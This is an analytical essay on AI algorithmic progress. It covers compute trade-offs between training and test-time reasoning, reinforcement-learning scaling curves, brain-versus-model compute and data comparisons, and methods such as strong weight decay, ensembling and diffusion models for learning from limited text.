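A developer who wants better answers can train a better model or give the existing one more compute when it answers. Ord draws on work by Epoch AI and by Jones (2021), who studied programs that play board games, to estimate that 1,000 times more test-time compute has roughly the same effect as 100 times more training compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in training compute matches about a 32-fold increase in test-time compute.

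Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and answers a question for a tenth of a cent. To match a model trained with 100 times the compute, it must use 1,000 times as much compute per answer, which raises the price to $1. The bigger model costs $9.9 billion more to train. It would have about ten times as many parameters, so each of its answers might cost one cent. That saves 99 cents an answer, which recovers the extra training cost after 10 billion answers. Longer thinking is therefore cheaper for rare, difficult questions, and training a bigger model is better for a product that handles billions of requests.

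This exchange works only when the model has some chance of solving the problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on a task called BoxNet. The model succeeded on 3.8% of first attempts, and solved 34.0% of the problems at least once when given 1,024 attempts at each. If it had a 3.8% chance on every problem, that many attempts would solve practically all of them. So its chance must have been close to zero on most of the remaining two thirds, and another thousand attempts would help very little.

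More training did help. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the same model solved 9.9% of the BoxNet problems on the first attempt and 51.0% within 1,024 attempts.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying which details of reinforcement learning matter. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters and measured how often it solved 1,000 maths problems that they had kept out of training. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

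R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C chip-hours, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as training continues. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

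The curve lets researchers distinguish a method that reaches the same ceiling sooner from one that reaches a higher ceiling.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Calculating the final layer with 32-bit numbers | Raises the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer formula for turning rewards into adjustments (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Raises the ceiling |
| Allowing about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Raises the ceiling, but slows early progress |
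| Practising on more problems in each round | Raises the ceiling, but slows early progress |
| A larger model (a mixture of experts) | Raises the ceiling, and passes the small model's result with a sixth of the compute |
| Sending new parameters to the model while it is still writing attempts | Speeds up training by reducing idle time |
| Rescaling the advantages differently | Almost none |

Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 chip-hours per test. Most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Restoring the older adjustment formula, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. In the new recipe, the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the small model but still helped the larger one. These changes overlap, as improvements to the transformer do, so a change with a large effect in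 one recipe can have almost none in another.

As with pretraining loss, when two methods have different ceilings, the compute-equivalent gain can be almost any size, depending on the target score. If the ceilings are 0.52 and 0.61, and both methods start at 0.20 with B = 2 and the same C_mid, the method with the lower ceiling needs 2.3 times as much compute to reach 0.50 and 9.5 times as much to reach 0.519.

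More recent work shows how hard it is to locate the ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted two formulas to each of two training runs. One was the S-shaped curve, and the other had no ceiling, with every tenfold increase in compute adding the same number of points. The two often fitted almost equally well. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, the model that practised only mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the one that practised both mathematics and coding levelled off. A short run may therefore not show which training method will score higher in a longer one.

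Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed compute budget, using about 120,000 chip-hours and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. As the budget grew, making more attempts at each problem worked better than only training for more rounds. The extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare successes on hard ones. The benefit eventually ran out. In one series, the researchers tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem, but 512 remained the best choice.

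Reinforcement learning has less dependable scaling rules than pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) says that the field still has no guiding principle for predictable scaling. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained small networks to play two computer games and predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. But in one game the best network size didn't grow steadily with compute, and they doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

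### Better odds or new abilities

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and learns to solve it every time has become far more efficient, but it could find the answer before training. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning does more than this.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study reasoning because a program can judge every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. The models got much better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt. Success within 16 attempts hardly changed, except in the smallest model tested, and more pretraining often raised it further.

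The individual moves help explain this. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move that had started below 5% probability into the model's top three choices. It also strengthened some wrong moves.

Results for language models are similarly mixed. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, training usually raised first-attempt scores but lowered success within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. BoxNet was an exception. The researchers also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may have been too rare in the original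 model to appear in 16 attempts.

Reinforcement learning seems to work better on a stronger pretrained model. In the chess experiments, models with a lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. This suggests that the gain from reasoning depends on scale, so Ho and Berg's 10x figure may hold only for models about as good as GPT-4o.

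The best way to divide the budget also changes as total compute grows. In the best runs of a chess model with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning's share rose from 5% to 32%. Early reasoning models devoted a far smaller share to it, which is one reason developers could keep improving them so quickly.

### Paying for every answer

Ord thinks this cheap growth is nearly over. In OpenAI's launch charts for o1, he found that a 100-fold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

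Such increases were affordable because reinforcement learning started with almost no compute. If it grows tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. If it already equals pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer thinking, which users pay for with every answer.

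In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord also attributes most of the original improvement to longer reasoning, whereas Ho and Berg attribute about half. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ho and Berg count Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longer ordinary answers as part of training.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that more thinking often costs less than more reinforcement learning, for tasks that the model can solve at all. It gives two reasons to doubt the rest of his argument. First, OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Second, better methods could make reinforcement learning more productive. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute with the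 best recipe as with an older one. If OpenAI's methods improved as much, Ord's 10,000x would fall to about 100x, and reinforcement learning would do as well as thinking. Those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so this is only a possibility, but it shows how sensitive Ord's number is to the training method.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is still a rate of about 5x a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly 5x to 10x a year. At 10x, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Costs can fall because models learn to reason more concisely and because developers distill a large model's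 reasoning into a smaller one. Epoch AI concedes that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in other work, so costs may actually fall more slowly.

That trend matches the one in *The Price of Progress*, where Gundlach and colleagues also warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. This is hard to see from the price per token, which fell more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If a token costs a tenth as much but a reasoning model writes 20 times as many, the answer costs twice as much.

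Rising inference costs don't always mean that progress is getting more expensive, because models now do longer tasks. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research separates the cost of doing a longer task from the cost of doing the same task better. Another Redwood Research analysis found that, on tasks a model completes about half the time, the model costs roughly 3% as much as human labour, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer.

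## How much room is left in principle

These gains don't show how much further efficiency could improve. People who expect much larger gains usually point to the human brain as evidence that a better way of learning exists. The brain certainly learns from far less text than the biggest models, and it may also use less computation.

### Thirty years of thinking

To compare the two, we need an estimate of how fast the brain computes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and made the estimate in several ways. He gave most weight to estimates of how many operations a computer would need to imitate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. He found answers between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

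Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so if a person's brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it has used about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much. The gap is much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule.

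| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | Thirty years of learning (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compute, relative to the brain's | DeepSeek-V3's training compute, relative to the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000x | 330x |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500x | 3.3x |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5x | 0.03x |

The comparison with Grok 4 implies a gap of at least 100x if the brain runs at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second or less. For DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, the same gap requires the brain to run at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second or less. Neither model has the same abilities as a person, so these ratios compare the compute used to produce different sets of abilities.

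Carlsmith estimated how much compute would be enough to match the brain, and the minimum could be much lower. His estimate covers doing tasks but not learning to do them. In a neural network, learning from a token takes three times as many operations as predicting it, and an imitation of the brain might have a similar overhead. He put the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at under 10%. At that speed, 30 years would take 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times as much as training Grok 4, which would make the brain the less efficient learner.

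### A lifetime of words

The gap in data is larger and easier to measure. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many. Patel also notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

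Evolution may have done some of the learning in advance. Patel replies that the human genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold a trained model, since frontier models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller, about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion base pairs carries only two bits. It could still hold a good learning rule, a wiring plan and a set of drives such as curiosity.

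A slow search can produce a fast learner. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) studies networks that, after long training on many related tasks, can learn a new one from little data, but only if it belongs to the same family. Evolution could similarly have prepared people to walk and recognize faces, but, as Sutskever argues, it is harder to see how evolution could have prepared them to program.

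People also bring a lot of earlier experience to each new task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 reply to arguments like Patel's, describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people played a simple platform game. When the researchers disguised the usual cues, such as recognizable objects and obvious ladders, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. A learning program that had never used most of those cues was largely unaffected. Prior knowledge therefore made people at least 10 times faster at that game, and players of the disguised version still had their understanding of space and cause and effect.

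The driving example has the same problem, since a teenager learning to drive has already spent 16 years watching things move. Patel says that even counting those years, people need 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla. The reply attributes much of this gap to the car's computer, which limits the size of the model, because smaller models need more data to reach the same performance. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, while the brain has about 150 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells).

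Steven Byrnes, commenting on the reply, proposed a fairer test in which a general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then get 30 hours in a car. He says no existing algorithm would learn to drive that way. The author gave a 60% chance that a known method could learn to drive as well as a person, but with a much larger model and about two years of driving experience. That is much more practice than a teenager gets, so part of the gap would be unexplained even if this hopeful guess were right.

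### What the senses add

A child also learns from sights, sounds and touch. The reply estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12, roughly 15 times the information in a training set of 40 trillion tokens. At the reply's rate of 4 bits per token, that equals 600 trillion tokens. Patel's estimate, which covers all the senses up to adulthood, is thousands of times lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens.

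Most of the difference probably comes from repetition. A person staring at a wall receives millions of bits a second and learns almost nothing. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on how brains differ from neural networks, attempts to measure the information in images, video or sound usually yield the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

Blind and deaf people provide better evidence. People blind from birth miss most of this data, yet their general intelligence is much the same as other people's. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Sensory data must help, but it is unlikely to account for a factor of 50,000.

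### Knowledge, and computation per word

Language models train on trillions more tokens than a person encounters, but some of that extra data gives them knowledge that people don't have. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even a poor language model has information on more subjects than any human, and that models can memorize whole pages after seeing them once.

Breadth can't explain why new skills also take so much data. Patel says laboratories hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, and that a model may attempt a practice problem hundreds or thousands of times where a student would do it once or twice. But a trained model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example in its prompt. Models therefore seem to learn quickly within a conversation but slowly when the learning has to change their parameters.

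The brain also does much more computation per word than a language model does in training. At 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours, a person takes in 32,000 words a day. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ per word. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, around 12,000 times less. The comparison is rough, because much of the brain's computation goes on seeing, moving and sleeping.

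*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* mainly argues that most known ways of learning from less data require more computation per example. If a laboratory cut the data it needed by 1,000x but used 1,000 times as much compute on each token, its compute-equivalent gain would be 1x, meaning it saved no compute. So although the data gap is good evidence that models could learn from far less text, it is weak evidence for a large saving in compute.

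### What scaling laws allow

Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to show why size alone wouldn't let a model as big as the brain learn from as little data as the brain does. Infinitely many parameters (N) would remove the term A/N^α but leave B/D^β, the loss from having too little text (D).

Suppose the parameter and data exponents are both 0.3. The parameter and data terms are then equal when a fixed amount of compute is spent optimally. If the parameter term vanished, the data term could double without raising the loss, so the model would need 2^(1/0.3), or about 10 times, less text. This matches Patel's figure. With both exponents at 0.37, the saving is only 6.5x.

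Patel assumes that developers divide compute optimally between parameters and text, but they don't always do so. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In such a model, the parameter term is about four times as large as the data term, and infinitely many parameters would reduce the text needed by about 200x. The model would still need 75 billion tokens, 375 times as many as a person takes in by adulthood.

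The same limit applies to any algorithm that only makes better use of parameters, but it allows a larger gain when measured in compute. An algorithm that used its parameters perfectly would halve the reducible loss of a well-balanced training run. To match it, the old method would need ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which is 100 times the compute. The law therefore allows a hundredfold compute-equivalent gain of this kind, though nobody knows how to achieve it. Learning from as little text as people do would require changing B or β, which describe how the method uses data.

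E, the floor under the loss, is only an estimate that researchers get by extending a curve. It may include both the true unpredictability of the text and patterns that the method can't learn. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce one of DeepMind's original fits and found that the published formula didn't match the data. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had made the predictions worse. The published error ranges were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500.

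Direct estimates of the floor vary too. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated from experiments with people that English carries about one bit of information per letter. *Computing Entropy Rate Of Symbol Sources & A Distribution-free Limit Theorem* (2014) gives 1.05 bits for the King James Bible and 1.25 for Shakespeare, while an earlier method gave 1.73 and 2.13. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that such estimates converge extremely slowly as the texts get longer.

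With about four characters per token, one bit per letter is a loss of 2.8. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a floor of 1.9 in their transformer experiments. The texts differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but models can clearly reach a lower loss than people who guess the next letter. Even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most tasks. We therefore can't infer much about how much more capable a model could become from its distance to the lowest possible loss.

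### Forethought's trillionfold estimate

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the largest published estimate of the room left. It concludes that better software could raise effective compute about a trillionfold (12 orders of magnitude). Forethought presents the paper as a rough research note.

Forethought's calculation starts with 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime. It puts GPT-6's training at 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that compute grows as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If one of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, the brain is five orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

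It gives sensible reasons for thinking a machine could beat the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing. The brain has to fit biological constraints, and evolution found its design by blind search. People also differ a great deal in ability, which suggests that the typical brain isn't close to the best possible one.

The numbers are much less certain. The assumed 10²⁹ FLOP is 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch's Josh You told the publication Transformer that making models 100 times larger every two years would require a tenfold increase in computing capacity each year, which he called unrealistic. Replacing the assumed figure with Grok 4's estimated compute reduces the first step from 5 powers of ten to 2.7, and the midpoint of the total to just under 10.

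The method also assumes that the larger training run produces a model no more capable than a person. The imagined laboratory uses 200 times as much compute as xAI did, so the estimated room for better algorithms is 200 times larger. If the extra compute makes the model more capable than a person, part of the supposed inefficiency is compute needed for that added ability.

The 4 to 10 powers of ten beyond the brain come from work by Tom Davidson and Houlden. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson said he had interviewed people about possible improvements and how much they guessed each would add. He called the allowance for improvements that nobody had specifically identified "especially ungrounded". This part of the estimate is best read as a set of informed guesses.

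Even if the trillionfold figure is right, reaching it would take 20 years at Amodei's rate of 4x a year. The gain could also come in steps of either 1.2x or 100x.

### When a multiplier stops making sense

Davidson has also questioned whether a single multiplier could compare a truly new kind of AI with the old one. In his example, doubling the compute under the new method improves ability as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. A tenfold increase under the new method would then be worth a 10-billion-fold increase under the old one. Someone who knew only the new method would see a tenfold increase in compute and perhaps no improvement in the algorithm. No single figure could describe the compute-equivalent gain, because it would vary with the size of the training run far more than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to.

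### Early ceilings

A field may already be close to the limit of its current method even if much better methods exist. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes an old dispute about this. One side thinks people working on a machine-learning problem soon approach the best efficiency possible with their hardware and data. The other expects many improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together save orders of magnitude.

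Byrnes associates the first view with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could plausibly have come close to the state of the art in about three years, if they had the computers, data and ordinary software of 2017 and a big budget. Byrnes agrees, except about new paradigms, which he thinks could be hard to discover. He regards his low tally for language models as modest support for the first view.

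Byrnes had not checked whether image recognition follows the same pattern, and it fits the second view better. Hernandez and Brown found a 44x gain over seven years on one of the most closely studied tasks in the field. But the later networks had new designs, and Byrnes could count some of those as new paradigms. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a new paradigm.

Some problems outside AI leave little room for better algorithms. Mathematicians have proved that any method of sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, needs at most about 19 million. No future algorithm can therefore reduce the worst-case number of comparisons tenfold.

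The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. Calculating it directly for n samples takes about n² operations. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that takes about n log₂ n, a gain of about 100x for a thousand samples and 50,000x for a million. Mathematicians had been using Fourier's ideas for more than a century by then, so a long period of study didn't mean the usual method was near its limit.

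We know how much room is left in sorting because there is a proof, but nobody has proved anything comparable about the computation needed to learn a language or write software. Slow progress within the transformer design is consistent with a limit. However, a researcher in 1960 who looked only at direct Fourier calculations might also have inferred a limit, five years before the much faster fast Fourier transform algorithm was published.

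### From existence to discovery

The brain offers little help in finding a better method. Carlsmith stresses that his estimates assume the right software, which "may be very hard to create". *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that since 1949 researchers have proposed many learning rules modelled on nerve cells. None has clearly beaten backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each parameter should change. Even the brain's true rule might have no advantage on a chip, because it has to work with slow, noisy cells that communicate mainly with their neighbours.

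Estimates of how much compute a better learner would need differ widely. Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Under Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, a chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 80 years to do as much computation as a brain does in 30. Byrnes's guess therefore requires either a much lower estimate of the brain's computation or a learner that is more efficient than the brain. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that training will need at least 1,000 times as much compute as the best consumer chip could provide.

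Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current algorithms lack something fundamental, but concludes that human-level AI is not close because nobody knows how to add it. Byrnes replied that the two positions sounded compatible, and they are, because an algorithm that needs little compute to run could still take decades to find.

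## Candidates for the next large gain

Several groups are trying to build models that learn better, or at least more efficiently. The most detailed experiments test ways to learn more from a fixed amount of text. Other groups want to process long texts with less compute, let models keep learning after release, run a tiny network many times on the same problem, or replace text prediction as the main way of learning.

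### Learning more from fixed data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that pretraining compute grows 4x a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. They ask how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute.

Kim and colleagues' experiments at Stanford used 200 million tokens of filtered web text. The obvious ways to use extra compute on so little text are to repeat it or to train a bigger model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text. After that, the model starts to overfit, memorizing the training text and getting worse at predicting other text. In the Stanford tests, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes for each.

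Their first remedy was weight decay, an old technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · (the usual adjustment)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. A parameter can stay large only if the data keep pushing it that way, which makes memorizing harder. Most developers set λ to about 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2 for their largest, about 30 times the usual setting. With these values, bigger models were better again, and the loss followed a simple formula:

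L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows without limit, the predicted loss approaches 3.43. The best loss with ordinary weight decay was 3.75.

The second remedy was ensembling. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start and a different order of training examples, then averaged their predictions. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the formula predicts for one infinitely large model. One explanation is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

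To turn these losses into a gain in data efficiency, they estimated how much text the standard method would need to do as well.

| Method, trained on 200 million tokens | Gain in data efficiency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 2.09x | Trained |
| One infinitely large model with strong weight decay | 2.29x | Extrapolated |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75x | Trained |
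| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 5.17x | Extrapolated |

The abstract gives a gain of 5.17x, but the largest gain from models that Kim and colleagues actually trained is 3.75x. They repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and, from fitted curves, predict that the gain will stay about the same with more text. That prediction depends on several layers of curve fitting. They extended one curve to infinitely many models, another to infinitely large models, and a third to more data. The last two curves were fitted to four points each. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on more than 9,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their largest test.

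Other researchers have confirmed the value of strong weight decay. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that setting the weight decay coefficient λ to 1.0 reduces overfitting by about 70%.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model, but distillation can avoid most of the extra compute. Kim and colleagues generated new text with eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Distilling even a single model into a new one of the same design could produce a model better than the original.

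### The 17.5x result in mathematics

Kim and colleagues also report a much larger data-efficiency gain, 17.5x, when they continued to train Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

This is the only result among the data experiments that both exceeds 10x and starts from a model people use. But the comparison is biased toward the new method, because the 73-billion-token run didn't have the same tuning. With the original developers' settings, 4 billion tokens gave a score of 30.6%. Smaller batches and repeated passes raised it to 35.8% with a single model, before any ensembling, which accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement. With the same tuning, the 73-billion-token run would probably have scored higher, and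 the gain would be less than 17.5x.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models offer another way to reuse text. Instead of predicting the next token as an ordinary language model does, a masked diffusion model sees a text with a random share of its tokens hidden and learns to fill them in, using the words on both sides. If r is the hidden share, its loss is:

−(1/r) · Σ ln p(hidden token | visible tokens)

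The training program hides different tokens on each pass, so the model gets new exercises from the same sentence. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25 million to 100 million tokens. The largest had 2.5 billion parameters. Ordinary models were better at first, but then overfitted. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model had gone through the text 50 times and the best diffusion model 500 times.

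They used an existing formula to estimate how much fresh text the repetition was worth:

D′ = U + U · R · (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

U is the amount of unique text, E is the number of passes, and R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. R is taken to be about 15 for ordinary models, based on earlier work, and is estimated at about 500 for diffusion models. By this formula, 100 passes through 100 million tokens are worth 1.6 billion fresh tokens to an ordinary model and 9.1 billion to a diffusion model. The formula overestimates both because it has no term for overfitting, and so predicts that more passes never do harm.

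Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters learned about as much from 500 million unique tokens as an ordinary model did from 1.5 billion, a gain of at least 3x. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding tests. Each run took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule, which is more than enough for a serious test.

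Both groups may have compared diffusion with a weak baseline, because they used the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, and Kim and colleagues had shown that models trained on repeated text need much stronger decay. Ni and colleagues argued that their settings were unfair to diffusion, since those settings came from years of experience with ordinary models. But most of that experience was with models that saw each text only once.

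*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by training models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens of text.

| Model | Loss with weight decay of 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion has a clear lead in the first column and none in the second. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the last column doesn't show that diffusion is worse either. Xu and colleagues found much the same in models with 140 million and 664 million parameters. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the gain to hiding random tokens, and finds that ordinary models do as well or better with suitable weight decay and random noise in training. Ni and colleagues had also added noise to ordinary models, but it didn't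 close the gap in their experiments.

Hiding tokens still seems to help a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on two copies of every text, one intact and one with some tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, it lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317.

None of these papers repeated the Python experiment with a better-tuned ordinary model, so diffusion could still have an advantage with 10 billion tokens. I would guess most of the reported 3x would disappear there too. Diffusion also takes more compute when text is plentiful. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite estimates of up to 16 times as much as ordinary training when a model sees each text only once.

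### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The largest public claim about learning from scarce text comes from the Slowrun, a contest that the company Q Labs started in February 2026 as the opposite of the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The rules in Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) allow entries in the unlimited track to use up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week. Other tracks allow eight chips for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours.

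The starting entry already used the Muon optimizer, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and a weight decay of 1.6. Contestants then lowered the loss quickly, using far more compute.

| Date in 2026 | Entry in the unlimited track | Loss | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 | About 6 |
| 27 February | Eight such models | 3.264 | About 54 |
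| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before it | 3.126 | About 130 |
| 19 March | Larger models that run some layers several times | 3.045 | About 700 |
| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 | About 2,200 |

Extra compute explains only part of the improvement. In the one-hour track, contestants reduced the loss to 3.195 by 26 April, about half the improvement in the table, with barely more compute than the first entry. A one-hour entry from 13 April did slightly better than an ensemble from 2 March that had taken almost seven hours. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 7x in six weeks, though the ensemble was an early attempt. The gain came from many small changes, such as shuffling the text differently and averaging the parameters from several points in training.

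On 19 March, Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble of ten models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from 1 billion. The code for the records is public, and Kim and colleagues used several of the same methods. But the tenfold figure is Q Labs' own, and it depends on how good the standard model is. Q Labs also says it is an open question whether the winning methods will work at larger scale.

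### Ten times less text, a thousand times more compute

The Slowrun's gain in data efficiency comes with a very large loss in compute efficiency. Q Labs says a small model can process the 100 million tokens once in about 30 seconds on eight H100s. If ten times the text takes ten times as long, that model could process a billion tokens in five minutes, or about 0.7 chip-hours. The Slowrun entry from the day of the announcement took about 700 chip-hours. If the two reach a similar loss, the new method needs roughly 1,000 times the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 0.001x. The standard model behind the 10x claim may be larger than the one in the 30-second run, which would make the difference in compute smaller.

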